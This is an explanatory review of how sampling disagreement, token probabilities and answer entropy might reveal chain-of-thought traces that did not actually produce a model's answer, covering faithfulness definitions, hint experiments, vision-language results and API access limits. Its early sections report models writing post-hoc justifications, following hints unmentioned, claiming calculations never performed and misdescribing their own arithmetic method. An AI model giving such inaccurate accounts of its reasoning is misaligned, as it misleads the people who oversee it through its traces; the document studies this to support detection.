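# Sampling disagreement, token probabilities and answer entropy as signs that stated reasoning did not produce the answer

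## Faithful reasoning, correct answers and confident answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question at once or write out a series of steps first. Researchers call the second practice chain-of-thought reasoning, and the written steps are the reasoning trace. Traces often improve accuracy on problems with several stages, such as mathematics, and people tend to read them as an account of how the model got to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% of them based a central claim on that reading. However, a model can write steps that had little to do with why it gave the answer.

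Most people who use language models cannot inspect the computation inside them. They can ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary, and sometimes they can also read the probability the model gave each token. It is unclear whether this is enough to detect when the stated reasoning did not produce the answer. One difficulty is that three properties are easy to confuse: whether the answer is correct, whether the model is uncertain, and whether the stated reasoning produced the answer.

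### Why the order of writing does not settle the cause

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Above zero, the same question can lead to a different trace and answer each time. Running the model again on the same question with the temperature above zero is called resampling.

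Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the two stages like this:

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

Here M is the model, x the question, c the trace and y the answer, and "~" means "drawn from". Because x appears in both expressions, the model still has the question, including any hint or bias in it, as input when it writes the answer. The question can therefore affect the answer through the trace or directly. The trace comes before the answer in either case, and Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned early on, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, against inferring from this order that the trace caused the answer.

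There is fairly direct evidence that models sometimes reach an answer without relying on the trace, their written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks and recorded their activations (the numbers that pass between layers of the network) at the last token before the trace began. A simple linear classifier could usually predict the model's final answer from these activations alone. The classifier did worst on logical deduction, the task where writing out steps improved accuracy most. Shifting the activations along the classifier's direction while the model wrote its trace often flipped the answer, and some traces then included invented facts that supported the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player.

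However, a model that has an answer early can still change it in response to a bad argument. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when Cox and colleagues put in a misleading trace instead, every model changed more than half of its answers on one of the tasks, spotting anachronisms.

Classifiers of this kind may also be detecting the model's next word rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested a classifier in the middle of a trace, just before the model named a candidate answer that it would later reject. On a synthetic puzzle, the classifier recovered that candidate 97% of the time and the final answer only 22% of the time, barely above chance. This is less of a concern for readings taken before the trace starts, when the next word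 is not an answer. On the same puzzle, the classifier found no sign of the final answer before the trace, so early commitment does not show up in every case.

### What makes a trace faithful

Lanham and colleagues use Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A trace is therefore faithful if the reasoning it states produced the answer. That reasoning doesn't have to be correct, so a trace with a multiplication error is faithful if the error led to the wrong answer.

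*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of traces with human labels, describes two main ways a trace can be unfaithful. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer that something else had already settled, such as a hint or a prior leaning. A typical sign is a long argument for the chosen option with little discussion of the others. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or to the answer. For example, a trace might restate the problem, skip the work needed to solve it, and then state a result.

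These categories are useful but slightly imprecise. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, presumably because the steps may happen to describe the reasoning that had already settled the answer. A trace can also be unfaithful without being post-hoc, for example if the model carries information in its punctuation or word choice that no human reader would notice. Since nobody can observe a model's full reasoning directly, the annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* had to judge from the text.

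### The dispute over omitted hints

Much of the evidence for unfaithful traces comes from one kind of test. Researchers add a hint to the question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and pick out the cases where the model switches to B. If the trace does not mention the professor, they count it as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava think this inference is too quick, because an omitted hint may only show that the trace is incomplete. A language model spreads its computation over a very large number of parallel operations, and a short text has to leave most of them out. To test this, they sampled many traces per question. For one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was nearly 90%. Two other small models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in a metadata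 tag or in black squares next to an option. This is decent evidence that gemma-3-4b-it can mention a professor's opinion, but it is less useful to a reader who has only one trace and sees no mention of the professor in it.

Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They took traces that a model had written under the professor hint without mentioning it, and placed them after the original question with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer still went up. So the hint had worked at least partly through the trace, which one would not expect if the trace had no effect on the answer.

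Barez and colleagues accept that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness, but they keep a more demanding definition. The steps must bear on the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the trace must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They say soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. On this definition, a trace that leaves out a hint that flipped the answer is unfaithful, because such a hint is about as critical as a cause can be.

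One of their examples shows where the disagreement lies. A right triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, so its third side is 13 cm and its perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may correctly work out the 13, copy the 32, and answer 32 without saying where the number came from. The written "= 32" may well have caused the final "32", and Zaman and Srivastava would be right to say that the text of the trace affected the answer. But the model did not get 32 by adding the sides, as the trace states, so the trace is unfaithful even if its words had an effect. An omitted hint is therefore a good reason to suspect unfaithfulness, but confirming it requires checking the reasoning that the trace does state.

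### One question, four cases

Imagine asking a model "What is 17 × 24?" twenty times. The correct answer is 408. The table gives four invented cases.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Every trace has 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. The model adds the two and gets 408 all twenty times. | The prompt contains the line "I think it's 408". Every trace has the same two products and the same total, but the model took 408 from the prompt. It answers 408 all twenty times. |
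| Uncertain | The model is shaky on 17 × 4. It writes 68 in twelve runs, 58 in five and 78 in three. It adds correctly each time and answers 408, 398 or 418. | The model has only a rough sense that the product is near 400. Every trace contains "multiplying this out gives", but no multiplication takes place. It answers 408 in twelve runs, 398 in five and 418 in three. |

In the confident row, the traces and answers are word for word the same in both columns, so the twenty outputs cannot be used to tell the columns apart. In the uncertain row, the answers spread the same way in both columns, although a careful reader might notice that the traces in one column show no working.

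Correctness is separate from both faithfulness and confidence. If we change the line in the prompt to "I think it's 418", the confident, unfaithful model may give twenty wrong answers. A model that writes 17 × 4 = 78 every time is confident, faithful and wrong. Shen and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch between faithfulness and correctness in practice, counting 185 unfaithful traces with correct answers and 189 faithful traces with wrong answers.

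Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports similar cases, observed inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, the model's stated reasoning was faithful, and the researchers found internal features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem needed the cosine of a large number, its response described the cosine as calculated, but they found no sign of any calculation. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

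The same model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. It gets the correct answer, 95, but when asked how, it describes carrying the 1, which is not the method it used. Because it gave this explanation on request, after the answer, the case resembles an unfaithful trace but is not quite an example of one.

### What an outsider can see

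*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a person sees only the text that the model produces. Grey-box access adds limited signals such as token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights, which are the numbers that the model learned in training, and the activations. Here, grey-box access means access to outputs, repeated samples and token probabilities, but not to weights or activations.

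The labels are not standard. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two levels and puts token probabilities on the white-box side, as does *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for measuring uncertainty. A "white-box" detector may therefore need access to the inside of the model or just a list of token probabilities. Many commercial interfaces do not return even these probabilities, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025). Sampling can sometimes replace them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) estimates an answer's probability from its share of the samples, so if twelve runs out of twenty give 408, its estimated probability is 0.6.

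There are only a handful of signals to work with:

- The log-probability of the answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens, given the question and the trace.
- Answer entropy measures how widely the final answers spread over repeated samples, and is zero when they all agree.
- Semantic entropy is the same kind of measure after grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "408" and "four hundred and eight".
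- Disagreement between traces is how much the stated reasoning varies among runs that end in the same answer.
- Prefix answer entropy is the spread of answers when someone cuts the trace off after a given step and resamples only the rest.

Researchers developed the probability and entropy measures mainly to detect false answers, the use that Kang and colleagues survey. A separate test is needed to show whether these measures also detect unfaithful reasoning traces.

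### How to score a detector

A detector gives each trace a score, and the usual measure of how well those scores work is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case (say, an unfaithful trace) higher than a randomly chosen negative case (a faithful trace), with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

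Suppose three unfaithful traces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four faithful ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each unfaithful trace with each faithful one gives twelve pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four faithful scores, the 0.6 is higher than three and the 0.4 is higher than two. The unfaithful trace scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it does not show how many false alarms to expect. In this example, flagging every trace above 0.45 catches two of the three unfaithful traces and wrongly flags two of the four faithful ones. At the same rates, a set of 1,000 traces with 30 unfaithful ones would produce 20 correct flags and 485 false alarms.

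A detector's measured performance also depends on what counts as a positive case. The classifiers that Cox and colleagues trained reached at least 0.98 on anachronisms and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, but the positive case was a "yes" answer, so these figures measure how well the classifiers predicted the coming answer. The seven traces above can illustrate the difference. If the ones scoring 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 had wrong answers, the wrong answer would have the higher score in eleven of the twelve pairings of a wrong answer with a correct one. The scores would then have an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting wrong answers, while their AUROC for detecting unfaithful reasoning would still be 0.75.

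## Token probabilities and what they measure after a reasoning trace

Anyone with access to token probabilities can get a signal from a single run, without resampling. Each output token comes with the probability the model gave it, which shows where the model was close to writing something else. When a model answers straight after the question, these probabilities are a reasonable guide to its uncertainty. After a reasoning trace they are much harder to interpret, because the answer's probability depends on the trace as well as the question.

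### Measuring a five-token answer

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" at once, without a trace, and writes "The answer is 408." Let p_t be the probability of the t-th token given all the text before it. The token's log-probability is log p_t (natural logarithms throughout), so a certain token scores zero and an unlikely one scores well below zero. Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over everything the model could have written at that position:

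h_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary. The table gives invented values, with 408 as a single token.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Alternatives | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | −0.22 | So (0.20) | 0.50 |
| answer | 0.90 | −0.11 | product (0.10) | 0.33 |
| is | 0.99 | −0.01 | comes (0.01) | 0.06 |
| 408 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 398 (0.25), 418 (0.15) | 0.94 |
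| . | 0.95 | −0.05 | ! (0.05) | 0.20 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.41, the probability of the whole sentence. This number shrinks with every extra token, so researchers usually correct for the length L. The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is its inverse:

length-normalised probability = exp((1/L) Σ log p_t)

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p_t)

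The five log-probabilities add up to −0.90, so the length-normalised probability is 0.84 and the perplexity is 1.20. The mean token entropy is 0.40.

The model's confidence in the number is the probability of the answer token, 0.60. The sentence probability of 0.41 is too low because it also counts the chance of a different wording, and 0.84 is too high because it averages the uncertain token with four nearly certain ones. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, the answer's probability is the product of the digits' probabilities. Here those would be 0.75 for the "4" (since 408 and 418 both begin with it), 0.80 for the "0" and 1.00 for the "8", which again gives 0.60.

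The entropy at a token's position can also change while the probability of the chosen token stays the same. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Committal uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, and distributional uncertainty is the token entropy. For 408, committal uncertainty is 0.24 and the entropy is 0.94. If the only alternative to 408 were a single token with probability 0.40, committal uncertainty would still be 0.24, but the entropy would fall to 0.67.

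### When the interface returns only the top few tokens

Calculating entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but a commercial API (the interface programs use to query a model) typically returns only the few most likely ones. If 408 has probability 0.60, four other numbers have 0.05 each, and 200 further tokens share the remaining 0.20 equally, the true entropy is 2.29. If the API returns only the top five tokens and the user rescales their probabilities to add up to one, the calculated entropy is 0.91. Using the top twenty raises it only to 1.03, because the other 185 tokens hold most of the missing probability.

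Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) note in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that an entropy calculated from the top k tokens cannot exceed log k, which is 1.61 for five tokens and 3.00 for twenty. The maximum over a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is 11.51.

A user can still bound the entropy. In this example, the top five tokens leave 0.20 of the probability unaccounted for, and no hidden token can be more likely than the least likely visible one, at 0.05. The hidden probability must therefore cover at least four tokens, so the entropy is at least 1.50. It is at most 3.53, the value if the hidden probability is spread evenly over the rest of a 100,000-token vocabulary.

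This loss may not matter much for catching wrong answers. Grünefeld and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a trace would end in a correct answer, using features such as how steeply the uncertainty fell over the trace. Classifiers that used only committal uncertainty did about as well as those that used only entropy, with AUROC up to 0.78. Truncation is a bigger problem for anyone following a particular answer, such as the one a hint suggests. If that answer is missing from the list, they know only that it is less likely than the last token shown.

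### Why a trace makes its own answer probable

In the notation from earlier, x is the question, c the trace and y the answer. The answer's log-probability after a trace is log P(y | x, c). The model's overall chance of giving that answer is an average over all the traces it might have written:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) P(y | x, c)

These two probabilities can be very different. The faithful but uncertain model in the table of four cases is unreliable on 17 × 4. In one run it writes "17 × 4 = 68" and then "340 + 68 = 408". After "The answer is", it gives 408 a probability of perhaps 0.99, because the trace has just stated that number. In another run it writes "17 × 4 = 58", reaches 398, and gives 398 the same 0.99. A user who saw either run alone would think the model was almost certain. They would have to sample several traces to estimate its overall probability of answering 408, which is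 about 0.6.

When the model copies 408 from a hint in the prompt, its trace also ends in "= 408", so the answer token again gets a probability of about 0.99. This high probability means that the answer fits the text before it, but doesn't show whether the calculation or the hint produced that text.

A low probability may be more useful than a high one. If a trace concludes that the product is 408 and the model then gives 408 a probability of only 0.55, something other than the stated conclusion might be favouring a different answer. The model might also be splitting the probability between different ways of writing the same number, such as in bold or in words. Checking the alternatives in the top-k list would usually show which explanation is correct.

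### The effect in vision-language models

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect, which they call implicit answer conditioning, in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared the same models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, on four datasets covering pet breeds, questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), expert-level questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and visual mathematics (MathVista). They also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that its developers had trained to write long traces without any instruction.

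The main score is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the error rate among the remaining answers falls as a model's least confident answers are discarded first. It divides the improvement over discarding at random by the improvement that a perfect ordering would achieve. A perfect confidence measure scores 1, one no better than random scores 0, and one worse than random scores below 0. The ratio is largely independent of the model's accuracy.

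The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. "Probability" is the probability of the answer's tokens, and "agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Dataset | Probability, no trace | Probability, prompted trace | Probability, reasoning-trained | Agreement, no trace | Agreement, prompted trace | Agreement, reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
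| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

After the model wrote a reasoning trace, the probability of its answer was a worse guide to correctness on every dataset. On MathVista this happened even though accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4%. Agreement between samples became a better guide on three of the four datasets, but its score halved on pet breeds. Welch and colleagues therefore overstate the result a little when they describe agreement as robust under reasoning.

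Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length cannot explain the rise in confidence. Confidence was higher when the final answer appeared more often in the trace, even among wrong answers. In one example, a model reading a length from an image settled on 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as the trace converged on it, and ended higher than when the model answered without a trace.

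The best evidence for the mechanism is an experiment by Welch and colleagues. They took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the trace contained the model's final answer, masked every exact mention of that answer, and recalculated its probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without a trace. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Accuracy cannot explain the increase, because the answers were identical before and after masking.

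The mathematics result is harder to interpret. On MathVista, masking random tokens made the ranking substantially worse, probably because the masks removed numbers that the calculation needed. All of these tests also compare confidence with correctness, and Welch and colleagues did not label any traces as faithful or unfaithful. Still, the masking result counts against using the answer's probability to detect unfaithful reasoning. Much of the increase in confidence comes from the answer already appearing in the trace, and it appears there whether the model worked it out or copied it from a hint.

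Averaging over samples does not necessarily fix this. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log-probabilities of several sampled answers. If every answer has probability 0.99 given its own trace, the average is 0.01, even when twelve answers are 408, five are 398 and three are 418. The entropy of those twenty answers is 0.94. Welch and colleagues found that Monte Carlo sequence entropy also got worse on all four datasets when they prompted the model to write a trace, even though it used ten samples.

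### Calibration along the trace

Ranking is only one way to judge a confidence score. Another is calibration, the match between stated probability and observed frequency: of all the answers that a model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

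ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident on every question and right on 70% of them, its calibration error is 0.20.

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) mainly studies the spread of answers along a reasoning trace, but it also examines token probabilities at each step. Zhao used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve 300 grade-school maths problems. For each step, Zhao averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens, converted the average to a number between 0 and 1, and compared that number with whether the final answer was correct. The calibration error was 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth.

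I think how the measure works explains the result more simply than Zhao's reading, which is roughly that the model becomes more overconfident as it reasons.

At the first step, the confidence values for all 300 problems fell between 0.802 and 0.818. Since 63% of the final answers were correct, a constant confidence of 0.81 would give an error of 0.18, nearly all of the reported 0.186. Confidence stayed almost constant at later steps too, so the rise in error must come from lower accuracy. Each trace keeps the same final answer at every step, so accuracy can change only because shorter traces drop out. The eighth step includes only problems that took at least eight steps, and these were probably harder.

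The numbers also depend on how Zhao converted log-probabilities into confidence. At the first step, four conversions gave errors between 0.133 and 0.265. Zhao describes the rise as monotone over all eight positions but reports a rank correlation of 0.27 (p = 0.45), whereas a monotone rise would give 1. The result is decent evidence that average token probability is a poor estimate of the chance of being right, but much weaker evidence that calibration worsens during reasoning.

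### Entropy before the answer

Token probabilities may show uncertainty early in the output that is gone by the answer token. In the shaky multiplication, the token after "17 × 4 =" could be 68, 58 or 78, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The entropy there is 0.94, and the choice almost determines the later tokens. A detector that checks every token can find this uncertainty even if the final answer has probability 0.99.

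Villani and colleagues built a detector of this kind, the Calibrated Entropy Score, to flag hallucinations, meaning false or invented answers. They first collect token entropies from a reference set of answers and define F(z) as the share of those entropies that are at most z. For a new answer, they take the mean entropy and the maximum entropy and combine them:

CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

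If 85% of the reference tokens have entropy at or below the new answer's mean, and 96% have entropy at or below its maximum, the score is √(0.85 × 0.96), or about 0.90. A high score suggests a wrong answer. Including the maximum helps because averaging over many easy tokens can hide one very uncertain token.

The evaluation covered ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 responses for each model-dataset pair and a small GPT model judging which responses were wrong. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC ranged from 0.568 on one set of factual questions to 0.792 on simple arithmetic problems. For GPT-4o-mini, it ranged from 0.621 to 0.744. Token entropy therefore helps find wrong answers using only one run, but the gain over plain perplexity was small. For these two models, the AUROCs of the two measures were within about 0.02 of each other on every dataset. Villani and colleagues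 also used the same 500 responses to build the reference and to test the detector, so the figures may be slightly too high.

They call a response "faithful" when it is not a hallucination, regardless of whether a reasoning trace produced it. They did not test the score on unfaithful traces, and they leave sampled outputs and long-form text to future work. They also acknowledge that when a model gives a false answer with high probability, the entropies can look just like those for a true answer. The detector would presumably miss a model that confidently copies a hint for the same reason.

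Grünefeld and colleagues found a similar signal in longer outputs. Their classifiers predicted correctness with AUROC up to 0.807, and up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. They compared the model's uncertainty about the next token in the trace with its uncertainty about the eventual answer at the same point, and most of the predictive power came from next-token uncertainty. In correct traces, uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly. The best scores used all their features, including some that require the model's weights, so someone without the weights could not reproduce them exactly.

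High entropy in the middle of a trace is ambiguous evidence about faithfulness. A model that is unsure of 17 × 4 and a model that writes out the multiplication without doing it both reach a point where several numbers are plausible, and the entropy can be 0.94 for both. Entropy shows where the text could have gone differently, but not whether the surrounding steps contributed to the answer.

### Temperature and post-training

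Temperature changes the probabilities directly. A model first gives each token a raw score z, called a logit, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For the three candidate answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 at temperature T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. Raising it to 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23. The entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.60 in the first case and rises to 1.06 in the second, although the model and the question are the same. Readings taken at different temperatures therefore shouldn't be compared without correcting for the difference, and a user needs to know whether an interface reports probabilities before or after the temperature adjustment.

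Higher temperatures also make the traces more varied, and each trace then makes its own conclusion probable. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) produces a single trace, but the token probabilities are still available. Villani et al. and Grünefeld et al. both used greedy decoding, so their results do not show how well the same measures work on sampled traces.

Post-training happens after a model has learned to predict text. It includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Reasoning models receive a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the reward usually depends on the final answer rather than the steps. This could change what token probabilities mean, since the model no longer learns only to match the frequencies in its training text.

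The Qwen3-VL-8B result from Welch and colleagues is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the reasoning-trained and prompted versions come from the same base model. When both wrote traces, the answer's probability was a worse guide in the reasoning-trained version on three datasets. On MathVista, that version's rejection ratio was 0.011, no better than chance, against 0.219 for the prompted version. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the reasoning-trained version did better, with 0.357 against 0.123. Welch and colleagues say the damage is greater in the reasoning-trained model, which is true on average but not for every kind of question. The two versions also write different traces, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training on the probabilities from its effect on the text.

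Uncertainty measured over the whole trace seems to lose less of its predictive value in post-training. On grade-school maths, the logistic-regression classifiers of Grünefeld and colleagues scored 0.783 for Llama 3.1, a standard model, and 0.786 and 0.727 for two small reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and Qwen 3. Another measure, how far each token's distribution is from uniform, was at chance for Llama 3.1 (0.491) but reached 0.728 for Qwen 3. These models differ in size and family as well as training, but the contrast suggests that a threshold or measure chosen on one kind of model needs rechecking on another.

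### What the main APIs return

Researchers can run open-weight models themselves and read the full probability distribution at every token. Users of the leading commercial models get far less, and as of late 2026 they often get no token probabilities.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove log-probability and temperature settings from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so neither offers token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, but that setting turns off the reasoning a user would want to check. Where log-probabilities are available, OpenAI attaches them to the output text, and it returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form.

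Anthropic's restrictions have a similar effect. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log-probabilities as "Ignored" in the layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface query Claude models. Anthropic's own interface shows a summary of the thinking, which the company says is "never the raw chain of thought". It returns the full reasoning as an encrypted block that developers must send back unchanged in later turns. Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores the temperature setting, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

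Google has been more open, at least on its cloud service, Vertex AI. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in the Gemini API on that service. The software library LangChain documents a limit of 20 alternatives per token. The paper's title overstates the feature, because Google's reference describes these values as scores for the response tokens, and they do not show why the model chose those tokens. A developer reported in the forum post *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacked the log-probability settings.

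Hidden reasoning makes answer probabilities hard to interpret, even with better access to them. The model conditions its answer on the full trace, while the user sees a summary or nothing, so a probability of 0.99 might reflect a conclusion in the trace that the user cannot read. The user also cannot mask a word in the hidden trace, as Welch and colleagues did, or cut the trace off after a chosen step. An outsider can still ask GPT-6 Astra the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, but only at the temperature OpenAI has chosen.

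## Answer entropy and semantic entropy across repeated samples

By asking the same question many times, a user can estimate how often a model gives each answer without needing any token probabilities.

### Majority voting

Researchers first used these counts to improve accuracy. In self-consistency, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, the user samples several traces for the same question, extracts the final answer from each, and takes the most common one.

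Voting helps when the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 408, and a model answers 408 with probability 0.60, 398 with probability 0.25 and 418 with probability 0.15. One run is right 60% of the time. A vote over three runs, with ties broken at random, is right 69% of the time, and a vote over five is right 76% of the time. But if the probabilities of 408 and 398 are swapped, one run is right 25% of the time and a vote over five is right 17% of the time.

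The size of the majority also works as a confidence score. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it like this:

agreement = (1/N) Σ_i 1[a_i = â]

N is the number of samples, a_i is the answer from run i, and â is the majority answer. The bracket equals 1 when a_i matches â and 0 otherwise.

### Answer entropy

Agreement ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Answer entropy includes them. If answer a appears n_a times in N samples, then

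answer entropy = −Σ_a (n_a / N) log(n_a / N)

| Split of ten samples | Terms in the sum | Agreement | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7/3 | 0.25 + 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 5/3/2 | 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 5/1/1/1/1/1 | 0.35 + 5 × 0.23 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

The last two rows have the same agreement, but entropy is higher when the minority answers are all different. For ten samples, entropy reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30, when no two answers match.

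The calculation depends on deciding which answers count as the same. For numbers and multiple-choice letters, a simple rule can treat "408", "408.0" and a bold 408 as one answer. Free text is harder, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

### Semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed grouping answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presented a revised version in *Nature*. The method has four steps.

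Farquhar and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They also sampled one at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer and checked for correctness.

The second step groups the answers by two-way entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", although it isn't a claim on its own.

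Another language model makes these judgements. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They labelled 300 answers themselves, and the model's groupings matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

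The third step adds up the probabilities within each group, and the fourth takes the entropy over groups. If g is a group and s is an answer in it, then

P(g | x) = Σ_{s in g} P(s | x)

semantic entropy = −Σ_g P(g | x) log P(g | x)

Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which two answers differ only in wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. The first two entail each other, so they form one group with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", all three answers would differ in meaning and the semantic entropy would also be 0.94.

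A user sees only the sampled answers, so the sum must be estimated, and the two papers estimate it differently. Kuhn and colleagues average −log P(g | x) over the groups, weighting each group equally. On the Paris example this gives 1.20, because the unlikely "London" counts as much as "Paris". Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to one and weight each group by its probability, which gives the expected 0.33. Values from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

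### The version that only counts samples

Farquhar and colleagues also describe discrete semantic entropy, which replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. If ten runs give "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once, the two groups' shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.33. The researchers needed this version for GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time. The two versions performed about equally well on models where they could run both.

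Counting answers is also safer when a model writes a reasoning trace first. The full version of semantic entropy requires the probability of an answer given only the question, but the probabilities that an interface returns after a trace also depend on that trace, so adding them up does not give the probability of a meaning. The share of runs that end in a given answer estimates that probability directly.

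Both versions depend on how the samples are grouped. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) found in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* that the published code occasionally put identical strings into different groups, and they fixed the error.

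Longer text needs an extra step, because two paragraphs can agree on some claims and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they measured the entropy across those answers and the original claim.

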